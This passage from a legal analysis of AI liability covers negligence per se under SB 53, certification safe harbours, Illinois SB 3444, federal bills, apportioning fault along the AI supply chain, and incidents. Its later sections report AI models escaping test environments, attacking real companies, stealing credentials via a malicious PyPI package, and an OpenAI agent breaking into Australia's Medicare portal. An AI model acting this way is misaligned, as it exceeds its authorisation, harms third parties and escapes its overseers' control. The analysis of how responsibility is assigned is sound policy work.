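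A hypothetical case can illustrate all four outcomes. Firm A, the large frontier developer in the earlier comparison of three firms, promises in its published safety framework that outside chemists will test whether each model helps people make chemical weapons before it is released, and that a filter will block requests for such help. A criminal uses A's latest model to make a toxic gas, which seriously injures 120 people at a railway station. One of them, a commuter, sues A. In one version, A skipped the chemists' test to meet a launch date. In the other, A kept both promises, but its filter worked only in English and the criminal wrote in French.

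### When breaking a statute is negligence

Under section 14 of the Restatement, a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the kind of accident that followed and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this *negligence per se*. The claimant does not have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, so A broke the law by skipping the test. The Act aims to prevent catastrophes, including chemical weapons attacks, and the commuter is a member of the public, so her claim looks strong on paper. But the effect of the violation varies by state. Under California's Evidence Code, it creates a presumption that A was careless, which A can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent company trying to obey the law would have done. Illinois courts generally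 treat a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence that the defendant can answer.

To prove causation, the commuter must still show that the chemists would probably have found the danger and that A would then have fixed it or held the model back. Claims based on many status-based duties would fail this test because those duties concern paperwork. A developer that forgets to pay New York's registration fee has broken the law, but paying the fee would not have stopped the gas attack.

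The statute must also have been meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had not built the pens that the law required for carrying animals, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claim failed because the pens were meant to prevent disease, although they would also have saved the sheep. By the same reasoning, the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could not rely on a breach of SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk to establish negligence per se.

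Section 15 also excuses a defendant that took reasonable care in trying to comply, which might cover an honest mistake by A but not a decision to skip the test to save time. SB 53's penalties for departing from a framework have no such exception, so A could be fined for an honest mistake that doesn't prove it was negligent.

Individuals cannot sue under Illinois's SB 315, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out. This does not necessarily stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary negligence claim and using a violation of the Act to prove negligence. People injured by speeding drivers do the same with speed limits, which only the state can enforce. But a judge might conclude that legislators wanted the Attorney General alone to decide the penalty for a violation.

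Section 14 also helps claimants against only some developers. Firm C cannot violate SB 53 because its distilled model is below the compute threshold. If C had skipped the same test and its model had caused the same injuries, the commuter would have to prove carelessness without relying on the statute.

### When compliance is evidence of care

In the version with the English-only filter, A broke no promise and violated no statute. Under section 16, A's compliance is evidence that it was careful, but a jury can still find that it should have done more. Suppose a filter that worked in every major language would have cost $300,000 and cut the chance of such an attack by one in 1,000. If each of the 120 injuries costs $5 million, the attack does $600 million of harm, so the better filter prevents $600,000 of expected harm. That is more than the filter would have cost, so under the Hand formula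 A was careless to leave it out.

The weight a jury gives to compliance should depend on who wrote the standard. If officials had studied chemical-weapon filters and specified one, a jury would have good reason to trust their judgement. Under SB 53, A can show only that it followed a plan it wrote itself.

Section 16 gives a company full protection in one situation, when a claimant faults it for omitting a precaution that would have broken a statute. If a privacy law forbade developers to read certain conversations, a claimant could not win by arguing that A should have read them.

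### A developer's own framework as the standard

Section 14 normally applies to standards that a public body has written. A wrote its own framework, so it could argue that it broke only a company document. The commuter would answer that the legislature made any departure from that document unlawful. Courts have had little chance to settle this, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

The framework could hurt A even if A won that argument. US courts often let jurors hear that a company broke its own safety rules, though those rules do not settle what reasonable care requires. A's promise would help show that A knew about the danger and considered an outside test practical. The promise might also count as an undertaking to protect others.

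This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose Firm D promises only "appropriate testing" in its framework and also releases a model without consulting any chemists. D has taken the same risk as A but has not clearly broken its framework. A's lawyers would notice this, and A might make the next edition of its framework vaguer, leaving the public and regulators knowing less about what either company does.

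D's vague framework also creates risks for D. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects, and D's may not say enough about them. A claimant could cite A's framework against D as evidence of industry custom. A careful developer with a vague framework has less evidence of its care to show a jury. These risks make an empty framework unwise, but a developer is still better off promising a little less than it intends to do.

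Evidence law already addresses a similar worry. If a shop fixes its stairs after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage repairs. The same rule would probably stop the commuter from relying on improvements A made to its framework after the attack, but it would not cover promises A had already broken. Treating those breaches as evidence of negligence, but not conclusive proof, seems a fair compromise, since A could then explain why it departed from an unusually strict promise.

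### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Other proposals would reward developers for meeting a standard. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, makes one such proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from tort suits over what users did with their models.

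Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with the technology. Several private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. Joining would be voluntary, so the system would also compete with existing law, and neither crossing a compute threshold nor releasing a model would force a developer to join.

The protection covers tort claims but not claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws, and software but not physical products such as self-driving cars and robots. It also covers only misuse. The gas attack is plainly misuse, so the commuter could sue the criminal but not A. If a developer's agents attacked another company without any user asking them to, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, the protection should not apply. Cases like *Raine*, in which OpenAI blames the user's misuse, would be harder to decide.

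The main objection is that a protected developer has no financial reason to exceed the standard. If the certifying body accepted A's English-only filter, the better filter would still prevent $600,000 of expected harm at a cost of $300,000, but A would save nothing by building it. By Shavell's reasoning, the certification standard would therefore have to be higher than one backed by liability. Officials would also have to update it sooner.

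Ball's best reply is that lawsuits are already a weak deterrent to disasters too large for a developer to pay for, and certification might prevent them. Exchanging liability protection for certification is much harder to defend for ordinary misuse such as fraud, where the developer could pay and liability works better, but Ball's proposal would protect developers in both cases.

### What SB 813 kept

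California considered a similar exchange in Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, which would have given defendants a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model or application by the time of the injury. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

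That defence went further than Ball's proposal because it covered more than misuse and protected customers as well as developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee added that customers would have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they found could help show that they had caused harm intentionally. Certifying bodies that competed for clients might also lower their standards.

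McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that applied only to developers. A claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The commuter could do this by showing that A had filtered only English. The presumption would have mattered most to claimants without such evidence, and claimants can easily lack it when the developer holds the records.

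The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains neither the defence nor the presumption. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit of a model under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm. This is close to section 16. An audit could help either side, because a claimant could point to one that found problems. The law creates no liability "solely" for failing to meet one of its standards, which probably rules out negligence per se but still lets a claimant offer the failure as evidence.

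SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for officially designating auditors, so the law may have little effect on lawsuits before then.

The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original defence, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company followed a good standard. The final text largely adopts their position.

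### The Illinois proposal to bar claims

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, filed in February 2026, would have gone further than a presumption. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a report on the model at release. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

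The gas attack meets this definition, so if A had kept its promises, the commuter would lose unless she could prove recklessness. She might be able to prove it if A's engineers had warned that the filter missed French, but it would be much harder if nobody at A had checked. If A had skipped the chemists' test, it would not have followed its protocol and would normally lose the protection.

A developer that had written a suitable protocol would also count as meeting the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's code for general-purpose models, or signed an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Read literally, this could protect A even though it skipped the test. A developer also needed no protocol or report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. And because a developer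 had to follow its protocol only until release, it could ignore a warning that came later without losing the protection, unless doing so was reckless.

The thresholds would have produced strange results. A careless developer could have been liable if its model helped someone injure 99 people, but not if it helped someone injure 100. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute, so Firm C would have had no protection. The makers of the largest models would have escaped liability for carelessness that could bankrupt a smaller competitor.

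OpenAI supported the bill. It told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low bar for developers. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

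SB 3444 would have removed the deterrent of negligence liability for any developer that met the bill's conditions and was not reckless. The bill's supporters could fairly argue that this deterrent is only partial, since victims of a catastrophe might collect little from a bankrupt developer, but partial deterrence is still useful. The bill also had no measure to enforce the safety plans.

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which provides for annual audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

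The table gives the commuter's position under each rule.

| Rule | A skipped the outside test | A kept its promises but filtered only English |
|---|---|---|
| Breach is negligence (section 14) | She need not prove carelessness separately, but must prove that the test would have prevented her injury | No breach, so the rule does not help her |
| Compliance is evidence (section 16) | A cannot claim that it complied | A's compliance counts in its favour, but she can still win |
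| Certification creates a presumption (SB 813 as amended in 2025) | If the model was certified, she must overcome the presumption, and the skipped test is strong evidence | If the model was certified, she can use the weak filter to overcome the presumption |
| Following a protocol bars the claim (SB 3444) | She can sue for negligence unless an exception protects A | She loses unless A was reckless |

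A federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis offers a narrower safe harbour. PYMNTS reports that the bill would protect developers only when licensed professionals use their products, and only if the developer publishes a model card (a summary of the model's properties) and key design specifications. A doctor can judge a model's reliability better than the commuter can, and has chosen to use it.

### Proposals to widen liability

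The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the federal government to use, and few precedents show how careful a developer must be or who pays when an agent causes damage. Several members of Congress want to answer those questions by statute.

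On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the remedy as damages. Neither article mentions a compute or revenue threshold. The draft seems meant to help third parties like the commuter, although A's model gave instructions to the criminal and did not act as an agent.

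Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act would make larger changes. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. A claimant would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". Customers who substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would be liable as developers, and contracts could not unreasonably limit anyone's liability.

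The draft would also cover financial losses, such as a shop's lost trade after a cyberattack. These claims might total far more than those from people with physical injuries. Covering them would make developers bear more of the harm they cause, but it would also make their potential liability harder to predict and insure, without increasing the assets from which they could pay.

Two years after enactment, Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many suits over content that other people provide. Chatbot companies would then lose whatever protection Section 230 gives them. The draft would preserve "generally applicable law", including judge-made law, so the commuter could still bring her negligence claim.

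The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, also relies on product liability. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a developer is liable if the claimant proves, among other things, that it failed to use reasonable care in designing the product. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants to go beyond compensation and impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users when someone misuses an advanced model.

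The next table compares three of these proposals with SB 3444. The list of possible claimants under the AI LEAD Act comes from Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

| Proposal | Who could sue | For what | What coverage depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Victims of a critical harm, if the developer was reckless, acted intentionally or broke the conditions | Claims under existing law | The model's compute or cost |
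| CLAIM Act draft | Third parties | Harm that a developer's agents cause | The agent's conduct, as reported |
| Blackburn draft | People who suffer physical, financial, reputational or psychological harm | Negligence, defective products and breach of warranty | Conduct, including a customer's modification or misuse |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of claimants, and the US and state attorneys general | Careless design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty | Conduct |

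Blackburn's draft also contains a status-based duty. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in federal evaluations or face fines of at least $1 million a day. If A did not take part and its model then helped the criminal, the commuter could argue that this violation was negligence in itself. She would still have to prove that an evaluation would have uncovered the danger in time to prevent the attack.

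## Dividing responsibility among developers, modifiers, testers and users

The commuter injured in the gas attack had only one company to sue, because Firm A had trained the model, built its filter and sold access to it. Different companies often do these things, and each can blame the others. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

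Thompson thought people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Several people can meet this test at once, and ignorance is a weak excuse for anyone who could easily have found out. He thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision, or to blame the organisation as a whole, because every individual in it then escapes blame.

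### What each party controls and knows

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a software company fine-tunes it to run equipment in chemical plants. The software company rents computers from a cloud host and hires an outside laboratory to test the fine-tuned model. A plant operator buys the system, and an engineer at the plant tells it to raise production by 5%. The system opens the wrong valve, causing an explosion that does $100 million of damage to nearby houses and shops.

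| Party | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training, built-in safeguards and who gets access | The model's known weaknesses, but not how each plant will use it |
| Software company (the modifier) | Fine-tuning, and which tools the model can use | How the modified version behaves, but little about the original training |
| Cloud host | The computers, and whether to go on renting them out | Who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what for |
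| Outside tester | The test environment and the choice of tests | How the model behaved in those tests |
| Plant operator (the deploying business) | What to connect to the system, and which steps need a person's approval | The hazards of the plant, but not the model's weaknesses unless somebody passes them on |
| Engineer (the user) | The instruction, and perhaps an off switch | The goal, and whatever the screen shows |

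*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a business at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk. Companies further up may keep it confidential, or may not know they have created it. The risk may also come from the way their products interact. The developer might assume, for example, that the software will ask a person before opening a valve, while the software company assumes the model will. Neither would find the problem by testing only its own product.

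The paper recommends that regulators keep the business at the end of the chain primarily responsible but also give duties to the companies before it, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. These criteria are sensible, but a legislator would still have to decide what to do when they conflict, as they do for the plant operator, who had the most control over the valve but the least knowledge of the model.

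AI agents make the user's responsibility harder to judge. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, whether it may delegate work to other agents, and when it should ask for permission. A human employee would be guided by common sense and the fear of being fired. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on agents that act very quickly and for reasons nobody can interpret.

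Mukherjee and Chang show how everyone in the chain could then escape liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and could not supervise the copying. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. They propose that courts divide the blame using a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another. The graph could show a jury that the developer allowed agents to launch other agents without limit, but the jury would still have to decide how much that mattered.

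### Rules that move responsibility along the chain

As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot determine or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold (10^25 FLOP for a model in the EU's upper tier).

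The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would become a provider above 1.2 × 10^25. Reaching that figure would take about 5 trillion tokens of further training. By contrast, a company might train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests with 10 million tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

This is one 500,000th of the amount that would make the company a provider. The one-third rule spares thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and they can check in advance whether it applies to them. But the rule is based on how much work the modifier did, and removing a safeguard takes very little work.

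Under product law, responsibility depends instead on the effect of the change. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. Where safety rules don't set their own test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Removing a model's safeguards could meet this test even if it took little compute. The modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect was in a part of the product that the change did not affect. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has probably consented to its customers' changes, so it may remain liable along with those customers.

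American courts have dealt with missing safeguards for decades. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a manufacturer had fitted a safety gate to a plastic-moulding machine, and the buyer cut a hole in it. A worker put his hand through the hole and was badly hurt. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, even though the manufacturer knew how the buyer used such machines. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder whose owner had removed the guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people of the danger of removing a guard. If courts applied these rulings to AI, a developer would not be liable for a safeguard that a customer removed, but could still be liable for failing to warn about what the model does without it. Senator Blackburn's draft would make some customers who modify a system liable as developers.

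Companies can also divide responsibility by contract. A developer might forbid certain uses and require the software company to reimburse it for any claims. The contract moves money between the two companies but does not bind the plant's neighbours, who did not sign it. The software company can also pay only as much as it has. If the developer owes the neighbours $50 million and the software company has $10 million, the developer bears the other $40 million.

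A contract that makes the parties share information may do more for safety. It could require the developer to disclose known failures, the software company to report new ones, and the plant operator to keep logs. But a small software company that accepts a large developer's standard terms can rarely insist on these requirements.

### Models that the developer cannot withdraw

If the developer of the chemical-plant model had published the model's weights, it could not correct the software company's copy, see what the company did with it, or cut off the company's access. The company might not even be traceable.

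The developer's best defence is that someone else made the dangerous version. That defence is stronger if the modifier added a dangerous ability than if it only removed the safeguards that hid one. Suppose a modified model scores 65% on a test of planning chemical attacks. If the published model scored 60% with its safeguards removed, nearly all of the ability came from the developer. If it scored 10%, most of the ability came from the modifier's data and training. A developer can measure this before publication by removing the safeguards itself. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI went further and fine-tuned copies of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

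A developer that skips this test can't plausibly claim that it failed to foresee the removal of its safeguards, because people routinely remove them from published models. It could still argue that the modifier would otherwise have used another company's weights. But if every developer of a similar model could argue this, nobody would be responsible for making a dangerous ability freely available.

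EU law moves some responsibility to companies that use open models. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that builds free and open-source software into its product is liable for the software's defects, even if the software's developer is exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market counts as the model's provider. This gives European victims and officials someone to pursue. But that company may know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model, and these rules would not cover a criminal who runs a private copy, because the criminal is not selling a product.

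If a dangerous copy of a model runs on a cloud host's machines, the host may be the only identifiable company that can stop it. Requiring hosts to inspect everything their customers run would expose a great deal of private work, and criminals could avoid this by moving to their own computers. Requiring hosts to act on specific warnings would be much less intrusive, and a host that received one would have the knowledge and control to comply.

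### Splitting a $100 million loss

A court that finds several parties careless has to divide the loss. Under the apportionment volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the jury compares how each party behaved, including what it knew about the risk, and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. Suppose the explosion in the chemical-plant case has bankrupted the plant operator, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the software company and 20% to the operator.

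Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the neighbours recover $80 million and lose the rest. Under *joint and several liability*, they can recover the full amount from any defendant that can pay. With *reallocation*, the court divides the bankrupt operator's $20 million share between the other two defendants in proportion to their fault, 5 to 3, so the developer pays another $12.5 million and the software company another $7.5 million.

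| Rule | Developer | Software company | Plant operator | Neighbours recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $50 million | $30 million | $0 | $80 million |
| Joint and several liability with reallocation | $62.5 million | $37.5 million | $0 | $100 million |

States differ. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as the damaged houses, but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

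Joint liability gives the developer a reason to ask whether its customers are careful and insured, since it may have to pay their share of the damages. It can also be harsh. If the developer were bankrupt instead of the operator, the operator would pay $40 million, twice its own share, and the software company would pay $60 million. Frontier developers will often be the richest defendants, so joint liability can make what a developer pays depend heavily on its size, which has no bearing on whether it was careless.

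The choice of rule matters most when one party is missing. Suppose an unknown person removes the safeguards from a published model and uses it to cause the same loss, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to that person and 30% to the developer. In a state with several liability where juries may assign fault to absent parties, the victims recover $30 million. Under joint liability, the developer pays all $100 million. Under the Restatement, a defendant that carelessly failed to protect people from a specific risk of intentional harm must also cover the wrongdoer's share, which favours the victims in cases like this one. A developer that publishes weights would therefore have to plan for users who intend serious harm.

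### The intrusions during Irregular's tests

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google broke into the systems of real companies during "capture-the-flag" tests run by a contractor, Irregular. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The tests should have had no connection to the internet, but they did. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI's models escaped from the test by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

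Anthropic looked for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed that intrusion. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached real systems, affecting three organisations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry, and used it to steal a security company's credentials. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

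Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for the error but accepted that both companies could have checked the connections, watched the runs live and read the transcripts more carefully. It had also chosen to run the models without the filters that its public versions use, and it says those filters would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A court would not necessarily treat that commitment about future precautions as an admission of liability.

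Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for the choice of name and says that Irregular left internet access on unintentionally. It adds that the models received the fictional target's internal addresses and had no instruction to attack the real one. Anthropic says that its prompt set no limits on where to look. Both statements could be true, but they point to different mistakes. If the addresses were clear, the models strayed from the target, which is a problem with how Anthropic trained them. If the instructions left the models free to look anywhere, whoever wrote the instructions should have expected the models to stray.

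The companies also disagree about how many mistakes there were. Irregular traces the incidents to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, choosing a better name would have prevented only the first incident, and the open internet connection was the more important error. Either company could have found that connection before the tests began.

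Meta and OpenAI gave shorter explanations. Both attributed their cases to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI's post, which Willison (2026) quotes, adds that its model exploited a real website after mistaking it for part of the test. These accounts explain why the models could reach the internet, but not why neither developer had checked whether they could.

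Google's three intrusions happened in May, and Irregular says it told the developers in late July, but Google did not disclose them publicly until September. Gemini guessed a password in one and used credentials it found in public online repositories in the others (The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Google notified the three companies. It said the cases did not warrant public disclosure because they did no harm, and did not count as misalignment because the model stopped when it realised what it was doing (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). But Gemini had already broken in by the time it stopped, and Google's reasoning would let each developer decide for itself which intrusions to make public.

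The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were or who is responsible for each fix. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents with one cause are still several incidents. He is right in law, because each company that a model attacked would have its own claim.

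Those claims would face difficulties. Most of the losses are probably the cost of investigating and repairing computer systems, and US negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. The main federal computer-crime statute lets victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access without authorisation, and the developers will say they did not intend any. A company that hires an independent contractor is also not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness. There are exceptions for work that is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions, and these could well cover testing hacking ability with the safeguards off.

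A claimant that overcame these obstacles would have a strong case on breach. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's six runs are about 1 in 23,500. But one check of the network would have covered every run, at a tiny fraction of the testing's cost. Irregular controlled the network, so it should bear a larger share of the blame for leaving it open. The developers should bear some too, because they supplied models without the usual filters, knew those models could hack, and relied on an assurance they could have tested.

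### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare files

An internal OpenAI agent carried out the intrusion in Australia, and no contractor's mistake explains it. While working on a question about medical spending, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government agency and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It broke in on 19 June 2026 and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. These details come from government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The documents also make it possible to divide up the delay that followed.

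| Period | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August, by which time OpenAI had recorded the breach | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, by monitoring the agent, or Services Australia, by monitoring its portal |
| 12 August to 10 September, when OpenAI emailed Services Australia | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach | 9 days | Services Australia, by passing on the warning faster, or OpenAI, by contacting senior officials |

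OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said it had waited because it wanted more facts. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical people.

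Kwon accepted fault for the response more readily than he assigned any fault for the intrusion, which he called accidental. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The portal did have a flaw that let the agent make the server carry out instructions without a password, and if Services Australia sued, a court might reduce its damages for that. But a weakness in a victim's defences does not entitle anyone to exploit it, and the agency had no say in whether OpenAI ran an agent without the usual safeguards on the open internet.

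It is unsettled whether anyone broke the law, and no court has considered the question. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent did not breach any current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but has not published the review's findings.

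Prime Minister Anthony Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make incident reporting compulsory and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). A reporting deadline would have addressed the 29 days if it covered incidents as minor as this one. California's deadline probably would not have applied, because nobody was hurt. A deadline that starts on discovery also would not address the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and it could discourage companies from looking for breaches. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and had alerted the government of New South Wales to a later intrusion within 48 hours.

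### Who answers inside the firm

Thompson's problem also arises within a single company. One team trains the model, another tests it, a third builds the filters, and executives choose the launch date. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advised on whether safeguards were sufficient, leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. Anthropic's policy at the time gave the most important decisions to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Outsiders can learn from these policies who is supposed to decide, but they need records to find out who made a particular decision.

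A useful record of a release would include the test results, known problems, staff objections, safeguards, and who approved the release and why. For a test like Irregular's, it would also show who had checked the network and who had agreed to switch off the filters. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, a signed record made at the time would settle much of the argument over who decided not to call the police.

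Some laws already make individuals answer for decisions like these. Each senior manager at a British bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager only if they prove the manager failed to take reasonable steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority raises concerns about applying this approach to autonomous systems, because it may be hard to find anyone with meaningful control.

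American law can be stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), federal inspectors found rats in a supermarket chain's warehouses and wrote to its president, John Park. He delegated the problem to subordinates, who did not solve it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent the violation. An AI executive who passes a warning about a model to a team that does nothing is in much the same position.

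The case for naming an officer is that it gives someone a personal reason to ask awkward questions before a release. If one person at OpenAI had been answerable for notifying victims, the company would have been less likely to treat the Medicare breach as a technical matter for a month. HeadTopics reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government was formally told. Either Altman knew about the breach and could have mentioned it, or he still did not know after some three weeks.

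Companies may appoint a scapegoat, such as a compliance manager who signs every release but has no power to stop one. Officers may also avoid written warnings so nobody can prove what they knew. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring the signature of someone who can stop the release, and by letting a court assume that a missing record would have been damaging. The officer should answer for failing to take reasonable steps, as in British banking, and not for every bad outcome. Otherwise the people best qualified to judge a dangerous model might refuse the job.

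If only the officer were punished, the company could pay the fine or replace the officer and carry on as before. The Australian review proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could penalise the company as well. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if an employee or agent pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. With a similar offence for AI, prosecutors would not have to show which of many employees was at fault. Both this offence and a requirement that a named person sign each release would apply to companies of any size, including Firm C.

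## How US federal proposals of 2026 combine the triggers

Congress had enacted no frontier AI safety law by early December 2026, although members of both parties had proposed several. Most of the proposals would impose standing duties based on the size of the model and the firm, with further duties triggered by a release, an incident or an official's finding.

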